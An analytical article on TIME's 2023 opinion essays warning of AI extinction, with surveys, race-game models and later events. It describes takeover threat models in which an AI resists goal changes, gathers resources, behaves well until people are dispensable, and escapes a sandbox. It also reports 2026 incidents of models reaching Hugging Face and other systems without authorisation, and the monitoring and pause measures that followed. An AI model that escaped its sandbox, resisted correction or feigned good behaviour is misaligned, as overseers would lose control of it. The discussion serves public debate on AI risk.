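# TIME's 2023 opinion essays on AI extinction risk: Tegmark, Grace, Hendrycks and others

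## Which essays on AI extinction did TIME publish in 2023, and what prompted them?

In 2023 the American magazine TIME published six opinion essays warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. One appeared in late February, four between late March and the end of May, and one in July. A seventh essay, by the foreign affairs columnist Ian Bremmer, appeared in late May and covered a wider set of dangers. All seven ran in the magazine's Ideas section, which publishes outside writers as well as TIME's own columnists.

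Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers or humanity do not share, and "alignment" is the effort to prevent this. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The writers worried about what would happen if companies went on to build much more capable AI. They did not think the chatbots of 2023 were about to kill anyone.

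### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. Microsoft, Google and others then hurried out their own AI products, as Mollman (2023) described in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’*. Within five months ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing internet application in history, according to The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?*. Microsoft's chatbot in its Bing search engine threatened some users and told others that it loved them.

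*Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023) opens with the Bing episode. TIME's *Otto Barten* author page dates the essay to 27 February, before OpenAI released GPT-4 and before any of the open letters. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

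They reasoned that an AGI could do AI research, since that is itself an intellectual task, and that better AI could then build still better AI. Once such a system has a goal, they argued, nobody knows how to change it, and the system would resist any attempt because a new goal would interfere with its current one. It would also tend to gather resources, since resources help with almost any goal (researchers call this instrumental convergence). In their example, an AI given the task of making a universal vaccine against a virus like the one behind COVID-19 might conclude that fewer humans mean fewer mutations, and design a vaccine that lowers fertility.

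When Barten and Yampolskiy's essay was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one reader questioned the first step of the argument. Humans have general intelligence, the reader argued, yet they lived for hundreds of thousands of years without knowing that they had neurons and still cannot rewire them to become cleverer, so why should an AGI be any better at redesigning itself? Another reader answered that language models could already write code, and that a future model would have the published research on how to build systems like itself. That reply seems right, since a program is much easier to edit than a brain, but it does not show that each round of editing would bring a large gain, which the feedback loop also needs.

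OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a halt to AI development in general, and TIME later corrected an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark that had misdescribed the letter on this point.

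The Future of Life Institute's page dates the letter 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) dates Bengio's signature 29 March, around when press coverage began. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute admits that someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended and that pranksters added false names. Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories early on, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 31,000.

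### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign, and he explained why in an essay TIME published on 29 March, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". According to his TIME author page, he is a decision theorist who leads research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on alignment since 2001.

He granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but complained that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The signatories had worried about AI that competes with humans, whereas he thought the real question was what happens once AI becomes smarter than humans. He wrote that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

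His prediction was that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. Several claims lie behind it:

- Developers do not understand the enormous arrays of numbers inside their models, so they do not know how to make an AI care about people or about sentient life in general.
- An AI without that care would treat people as material for its own purposes.
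- Humans would lose any conflict with it. It would think far faster than they do, and it need not stay inside computers: laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers send by email, which could give an AI a way to build things in the physical world.
- There would be no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one.

He wrote that the field had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half that time, or 30 years or more. He said that OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work and that its rival DeepMind had no plan at all.

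The weak point is the move from the first claim to the second. If nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, the result is unpredictable. To conclude that death is nearly certain, one must also accept that almost any goal, pursued hard enough by a powerful system, leaves no room for humans. Yudkowsky gave that premise little more than a line, about an AI that neither loves nor hates you but has other uses for your atoms. Barten and Yampolskiy had at least sketched an argument for it. In 2026, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, still called human extinction the most likely outcome if anyone develops superintelligence soon with anything like current methods.

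He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that developers use to train AI, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. They would lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

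Critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence because he had proposed airstrikes, and some thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He responded in notes on 30 and 31 March. He argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who proposes one should be honest about the force it may require. He added that people ordinarily distinguish lawful force from violence, which is why few describe taxation as violent. He also denied proposing any first use of nuclear weapons. He said he meant a conventional strike, which carried a nuclear risk because of how the other country might retaliate.

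This defence is partly right. The essay does not propose nuclear strikes, and it is fair to distinguish lawful force from violence where states have agreed to a treaty. The distinction applies much less well to a state that has not agreed. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only those who sign them, and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is little evidence of the risk he was asking governments to take.

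He also argued that a coalition should announce its red lines early, because vagueness about what would trigger military action had helped start both world wars. That is a good reason for a coalition to be clear about such a policy, but not a reason to adopt one.

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone who thinks it nearly certain can rationally accept a real chance of nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. The choice is harder for someone who puts the danger at 10%, because most of the datacentres targeted would never have produced a lethal system, and each strike would still risk war. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan, but he presented it as what survival would require.

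### The extinction statement and the essays of late May

*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) came next, on 25 April. Tegmark compared the public response to superintelligence with the denial of an approaching asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*, and defended the six-month pause. TIME's *Max Tegmark* author page identifies him as a professor doing AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had issued the pause letter.

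The second public warning, issued on 30 May, was a single sentence. Hundreds of researchers and executives declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement does not call for a pause or any other specific policy, which may help explain why the heads of companies racing to build AI could sign it.

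Two more essays followed on 31 May, both citing the statement near the start. Grace (2023), in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, argued that AI itself might win a race to build it, so rushing could be the losing move. She is lead researcher at the nonprofit AI Impacts, according to the magazine profile *OK DOOMER*. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, argued that competition will favour AI systems that gain influence and are hard to switch off. He directs the Center for AI Safety, so like Tegmark he was writing in support of a public appeal from his own organisation.

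Bremmer's *How the World Must Respond to the AI Revolution* appeared at about the same time as the essays on extinction but did not share their thesis. The online version shows no date, though Grace's essay links to it, which suggests that it was up by about the end of May. The print version, *The AI détente* (Bremmer, 2023), ran in the issue of 12 June, whose cover raised the prospect of the end of humanity. Bremmer, an editor-at-large at TIME, expected AI to become the most powerful engine of prosperity in history. His list of risks includes convincing bots and fake video, state surveillance, criminals who use AI to write malware or design bioweapons, inequality, and the loss of jobs faster than workers can retrain, but not extinction. He suggested that the most important challenge of all might be people's growing reliance on machines for companionship. When he wrote about war, he saw the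 danger in the technological rivalry between the United States and China, not in an AI with goals of its own.

### Barten's July essay and the range of remedies

On 20 July, Barten published another TIME essay, *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet for Preventing Extinction*, with Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI. They could point to political support that had not existed in February. The UN Secretary-General had echoed the extinction statement, and so had Britain's prime minister, who was putting £100 million into AI safety research.

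Their core argument, close to the February one, was that AI would improve itself until it became a superintelligence, and that humanity would die as a side effect of whatever goal it pursued, much as people wipe out other species while growing food. They also discussed alignment. People disagree about values, which leaves open whose values a superintelligence should have, and developers could not yet make even existing models reliably pursue the goals they intended.

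They argued that humans would lose a conflict with AI by comparing it to a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, in which anyone can predict that Carlsen will win even though nobody can predict the moves. Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison with a child playing the chess program Stockfish. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that anyone can beat Stockfish if it gives up enough pieces at the start, and that we know Carlsen would win only because of his record against other players. No such record exists for a conflict between humans and AI. A second reader thought AI would start with advantages in speed and in the knowledge it had absorbed. The exchange at least shows that the analogy assumes the two sides start roughly level.

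On remedies the authors were much further apart than on the danger.

| Author and date | Who should act | What should stop | What else, or until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barten and Yampolskiy, 27 February | AI companies, researchers | Nothing specific | Many more than the roughly 100 people then studying misalignment; urgent work on safety methods and international regulation |
| Yudkowsky, 29 March | All governments | All large training runs | No end date; force against violators |
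| Tegmark, 25 April | AI companies | Training beyond GPT-4 | Six months, to put safety standards in place |
| Grace, 31 May | Developers, governments | Nothing specific | Slower work, commitments that others can check, regulation and agreements |
| Hendrycks, 31 May | Governments | Nothing specific | Regulation before something goes wrong; funding so that safety research keeps pace |
| Bremmer, about 31 May | The UN, the United States, China | Nothing specific | A scientific panel like the one on climate change, an agency like the one for atomic energy, an arms control agreement |
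| Barten and Meindertsma, 20 July | Governments, starting with the US and UK | Training of models likely to exceed GPT-4 | Until regulators are sure that a model will not set off an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover |

Tegmark defended a pause of fixed length. Barten and Meindertsma wanted a legal ban on going past the danger line until there was a decisive solution to alignment and some way of combining humanity's conflicting values. Nobody has ever managed the second, so in practice their pause could last about as long as Yudkowsky's shutdown. Both the ban and the shutdown rely on limits to computing power that tighten as algorithms improve. They differ mainly in enforcement. Barten and Meindertsma looked to national law, then a treaty and controls on hardware, and unlike Yudkowsky, they did not mention airstrikes.

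When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, it admitted that it expected the necessary coordination to take longer. It hoped a pause would push companies and governments to begin. In a 2025 statement, the institute instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

Otto Barten later compared a pause with testing each new model for dangerous abilities after training, which many people saw as the more moderate option. He thought the two differed mainly in timing, because somebody would still have to stop if a test found a dangerous ability. He wanted to start early because companies, governments and the public need time to reach agreement. He also acknowledged that better chips and algorithms would eventually let many more developers build powerful models, and that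 nobody yet knew how to sustain a pause for more than a few years.

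## What does Tegmark's "Don't Look Up" essay argue, and how well has it held up?

Tegmark began by imagining that astronomers had found an asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Governments would presumably rush to deflect it. Half of AI researchers, he wrote, give AI the same odds, yet the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. This reminded him of *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an asteroid but celebrity gossip, lobbying and political convenience get in the way.

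In the rest of the essay, Tegmark took thirteen common responses to AI risk, reworded each as a remark about the asteroid, and answered it. In four of them, people deny that superintelligence is possible or near. Some say only brains can be intelligent, and Tegmark replied that intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as carbon. Others expect AGI to take many decades, talk as if progress will stop at AGI, or doubt that AI could improve itself quickly.

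Other people accept that superintelligence may come but deny that it is dangerous enough to justify holding back. They give four more arguments: we will be fine, the industry has taken enough precautions, the technology is too valuable to delay, and China would get there first. Tegmark agreed that the technology is valuable, and thought a superintelligence might end disease and poverty if somebody first worked out how to align it.

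Three more responses amount to resignation: humanity deserves its fate, AI is our natural successor, or the outcome is inevitable. Tegmark replied to the second that the successor might lack consciousness, compassion or morality, and to the third that not trying guarantees failure. The remaining two responses are about whether to discuss the subject at all.

An obvious weakness of the asteroid comparison is that astronomers can measure an orbit and calculate the odds of an impact, while AI researchers have nothing comparable to measure. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used asteroids to argue the other way in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They wrote that humanity spends little on defence against real asteroids because a large strike is improbable and other problems are more pressing. Both arguments therefore depend on how likely the catastrophe is, and Tegmark took his estimate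 from a survey.

### The survey behind the comparison

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which Katja Grace ran with Ben Weinstein-Raun. They selected about 4,270 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered at least some of the questions, a response rate of 17%.

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5%, while 48% of respondents gave it at least 10% and 25% gave it zero.

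Tegmark presented 48% of respondents as half of all AI researchers, left out the assumption that the machines will exist, and described the outcome only as extinction. Grace was more careful in her own TIME essay a month later, writing that nearly half of more than 550 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome of this kind.

The looser wording doesn't matter much. AI Impacts also asked smaller groups directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their answers were at least as high. The team repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from authors at six publication venues, a response rate of 15%.

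| Respondents' estimate of the chance that | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (16%) | 5% (16%) |
| human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% (21%) | 10% (19%) |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | – | 5% (14%) |

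On the question Tegmark used, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. On the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, that share ranged from 41% to 51%, and it exceeded half only on the question about losing control. This is odd because losing control is just one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route should be less likely than extinction by any route. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests the numbers are rough.

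Several researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruism funders, who have long treated AI as an existential risk.

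In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace addressed the suspicion that worried researchers had been more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also lends some support to Dietterich's complaint, because those respondents had hardly considered the question. Grace also conceded that some respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes other than literal extinction.

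The precaution with the invitation was worthwhile. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question, put the risk at 50.5% on average, and attributes the gap partly to their having chosen to attend.

AI researchers are not expert forecasters, as Grace and colleagues acknowledged. Their respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The error is little evidence about extinction, but it supports Tegmark against people who thought advanced AI was a long way off.

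A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), questioned 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The least worried tended to know the least about safety research. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, although Tegmark's argument for extinction depends on it. However, Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a safety fellowship, which probably strengthened the link between knowledge and worry.

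Tegmark could have made nearly the same case with the median, since a 5% chance of extinction would also justify a mission to deflect an asteroid. The surveys show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

### The intelligence explosion

To people who expect progress to level off near human ability, Tegmark replied with an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965:

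1. Suppose that a machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Tegmark also gave a reason to expect this to happen fast. Much technology improves exponentially because people use each year's technology to build the next year's. Human research takes years, but he argued that as AI does more of the work, each doubling could take weeks or hours. Growth would stop only at the limits of physics, which he put at about 10<sup>33</sup> times the computing power of the best 2023 hardware.

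When he quoted Good, Tegmark inserted a note saying that Good's machine is what we now call AGI. This skips a step, because AGI need only manage *most* human intellectual tasks, whereas Good's machine is far better than everyone at all of them. A machine that only matches a skilled AI researcher could still speed up research a great deal, because a company could run thousands of copies. But Good's argument, like Barten and Yampolskiy's, doesn't guarantee that each round of improvement brings a large enough gain to keep the process going.

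Some sceptics thought that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to improve themselves rapidly. Tegmark answered that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. Humans became powerful by inventing printing, universities and computers, not by growing bigger brains. He argued that better designs than GPT-4 must exist, since Einstein's brain ran on 12 watts and was better at physics after learning from far less data.

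The survey that supplied Tegmark's opening statistic only partly supports him on how quickly superintelligence would arrive. In 2022, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that they would arrive within thirty. The medians were the same in 2023. Tegmark used the survey for the size of the danger, but for its speed he cited a forecasting site with a more alarming prediction, a gap of under a year between AGI and superintelligence.

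Events since then have supported him on the pace of progress. The evaluation group METR measures models' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research, METR found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

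He also seems to have been right that progress would not come only from training larger models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This complicates Tegmark's picture of doublings within hours, because an AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for experiments to run and for someone to build more chips.

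Neither source settles whether an explosion will happen. If one were under way, doubling times should keep getting shorter as AI took over the research, and a single doubling time cannot show that. It also cannot show how much of the improvement comes from AI's own work and how much from the people using it.

### Extinction as a side effect

Tegmark's second main argument explains why a superintelligence might kill people without wanting to. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct, he wrote, because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns, not because they hated rhinos. Like Barten and Yampolskiy, he expected a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal to preserve itself and gather resources. He imagined it removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, but thought humans would more likely die from a side effect they could predict no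 better than the rhinos could have predicted theirs.

The argument needs a reason to expect an AI's goals to differ from ours. Tegmark said little about this except that nobody had a trustworthy plan for alignment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version. It starts from the difficulty of specifying what we want. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The paper then adds a step that Barten and Yampolskiy had also relied on, that an AI with the wrong goal would resist correction. It concludes that people would lose if the AI were also superintelligent by then. Risto Uuk works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

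Richards and colleagues objected that more intelligent species do not usually exterminate others. In the Late Devonian period, for example, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped kill off three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants. They argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment, and that AI is not in a position to do any of these. Because AI relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs, they argued, a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive, much as we have reason to keep the plants that make our oxygen.

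Tegmark's argument does not assume that intelligence alone leads to extermination, though this is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks it does. The Devonian example supports his argument, because the plants killed other species without intending to, by changing the air. A more intelligent species could do the same on purpose or by accident, and would be harder to stop.

The point about dependence is stronger, but it may not last. Richards and colleagues accept that if machines ran the whole chain from mining to chip factories, a superintelligence might decide that people were a drain on resources. They think this is a long way off, and that each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. But companies have good commercial reasons to automate each of those steps. An AI would also have a reason to behave well for as long as it needed people, so good behaviour during the early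 steps would be weak evidence of how it would behave later. I. J. Good's argument doesn't cover how quickly machines could take over physical work, and the extinction argument depends on that at least as much as on intelligence.

The rhino comparison is also weaker than it looks because many people care about rhinos, and conservationists have kept other kinds of rhino alive. A superintelligence with even a little concern for humans might leave us enough room to survive, so Tegmark's argument depends on its goals leaving us out almost entirely.

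### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often said the extinction essays drew attention away from problems AI was already causing. Tegmark listed many such problems, including bias, mass surveillance, job losses and cyberattacks, and wanted more work on all of them. But he thought these problems would stop mattering if everyone died, so refusing to discuss superintelligence because of them was like refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because of climate change.

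That is an argument that extinction deserves the attention. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the separate question of whether it takes attention from other things. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be. In the third experiment, people rated all three.

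The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

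One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The effect fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people indifferent to bias or job losses. But they measured individuals' concern just after reading a few headlines, not how governments, funders or newspapers divide their time and money. Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about institutions, because a government passes only so many laws a year and rules aimed at a future superintelligence may do little for workers or privacy.

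There is not much evidence for this institutional version either. Swoboda and colleagues considered the claim that talk of existential risk had drawn money into AI and so made existing harms worse. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings had caused this. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had both attracted the investment and prompted the warnings.

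### The "don't-do list" and OpenAI's pauses

Tegmark responded to those who thought the industry had taken enough precautions by listing things that developers of powerful AI should not do. They should not teach it to code, which would help it improve itself, or connect it to the internet, where it could learn to manipulate people. They should not give it a public API, an interface that lets outsiders build it into their own software, or start an arms race. He called these rules conventional wisdom, without saying who held them, and pointed out that the industry had already broken them all.

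Companies have since gone much further in teaching AI to code, the first item on Tegmark's list of things not to do. METR found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A company that followed the list would probably have had little to sell, since coding tools and APIs are a large part of the business. That may be why Tegmark thought self-regulation had failed, but he did not discuss what people would have lost if it had succeeded.

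The rule about the internet looks better than it did in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI said that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, after someone mistakenly left them with an internet connection. In these incidents, models reached external systems that their developers had not meant them to reach, but they did not acquire power over people in the way Tegmark feared.

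OpenAI responded in August by announcing that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it also introduced monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test.

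A second pause followed when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has adopted one of Tegmark's four rules, at least for training, after an incident that showed why the rule might be needed.

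Tegmark also wrote that "no player can pause alone". Taken literally, this was wrong, because OpenAI paused twice without waiting for its rivals. But Tegmark was defending a six-month halt, while OpenAI's pauses each lasted two weeks or less and dealt with particular security problems. No leading company has tried a pause of anything close to six months.

METR's figures give a rough idea of the difference. If a company made no progress for two weeks while its rivals kept to the recent trend, their models would handle tasks about 9% longer than its own could. After six months without progress, the rivals' tasks would be about three times as long.

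## Does competition force AI developers to rush? Grace's and Hendrycks's answers

A developer that stops for six months falls far behind, and many people in the field think stopping would do more harm than good because a reckless laboratory would build the dangerous system if a careful one paused. Katja Grace answered this argument in her essay of 31 May. Dan Hendrycks, whose essay appeared the same day, worried about a more gradual kind of competition, which her answer mostly doesn't cover.

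### Why Grace thought rushing could be the losing move

People who argue that competition forces AI developers to rush often talk about what "we" should do, meaning Western researchers or even a single company. As Grace explained in TIME, they are treating AI as a classic arms race, in which two countries keep buying weapons and neither gains an advantage, but if one stopped, it would lose the war.

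Grace replied that one side can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI. Whether a developer benefits from rushing also depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one developer's safety work protects everyone, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. It also depends on how much the danger grows as more developers speed up, and on how they respond to each other.

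She also pointed out that developers' interests differ from everyone else's. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors hoping for fame or money may care a lot, and talk of an arms race encourages them.

Grace's own analogy was a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. But one person thinks Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. The analogy captures the shared danger well, because the ice breaks under everyone no matter who runs. But it assumes there are enough riches for all. People who favour racing usually think whoever arrives first will take everything, and Grace's short essay doesn't show that they are wrong.

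### The games behind the argument

Five months earlier, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) had modeled the problem as a set of games with numerical payoffs. In the first, two sides each choose whether to build. A side loses one unit if it builds, and takes ten units from its rival if it outbuilds it. In the second, which she called the suicide race, building by either side destroys everything, so both sides lose ten units and each builder loses one more. In the third, building has a 50% chance of causing destruction, so each payoff is the average of the corresponding payoffs in the first two games.

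| One side's payoff if | Arms race (no chance of doom) | 50% chance of doom | Suicide race (certain doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| it builds alone | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| its rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the arms race, each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. In the suicide race, each side does better by not building, even if the other builds. At 50%, each side does better by matching the other, holding back if the other holds back (0 against −1) and building if the other builds (−6 against −10). This is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt or trust game.

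Grace did not calculate the point where one game becomes another, but her numbers are enough to calculate it. Let *p* be the probability that building AI ends in doom.

- If the rival holds back, building pays 9 − 20*p*, which is better than 0 as long as *p* is below 45%.
- If the rival builds, building pays −1 − 10*p*, which is better than −10 as long as *p* is below 90%.

So building always pays below 45%, each side should match the other between 45% and 90%, and building never pays above 90%.

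Grace warned that she had made the numbers up, and she treated extinction as no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%, but the 90% threshold doesn't move. A side that expects its rival to build AI faces the same risk of extinction whatever it does, so a larger loss from extinction gives it no extra reason to hold back.

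Ignoring the small cost of building, the lower threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. At a 5% risk, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, doom would have to be more than 19 times as bad as winning is good for a mutual halt to hold without enforcement. Most people would probably say extinction is at least that bad, but a ruler or executive who cares mainly about power might not.

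Tegmark (2024) also called the contest a suicide race in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, arguing against a proposal that Congress fund a crash programme to build AGI. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, he says that whoever gets AGI first will lose control of it. He expects the United States and China to realise this and press other countries to sign a moratorium. If he is right about losing control, no side needs to trust any other, because building is a mistake even when a rival builds. On Grace's numbers, this holds only if the risk is above 90%, far higher than most surveyed researchers think likely. The argument that the contest is a coordination game works at a much lower risk, but it requires the sides to trust each other.

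### Can rivals agree to stop?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They found four possible situations:

- Both states pause whatever the other does, because they think a catastrophe would be so costly.
- Both race, even if they know it may ruin them.
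- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.
- The leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.

Racing dominates when the two states are nearly level, and Roussel and colleagues think there is only limited room for a moratorium at present. But the bar for a mutual pause in their formulas is fairly low. If the states are exactly level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, a mutual pause can hold when leaders think losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if that ratio were nearly nine. The bar is low partly because the model assumes that pausing removes the danger completely and that a state that pauses may still win.

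The paper argues that leaders have taken the danger more seriously since 2023. Its evidence includes the open letters, opinion polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office, as Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). Two of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of prohibition the paper defends.

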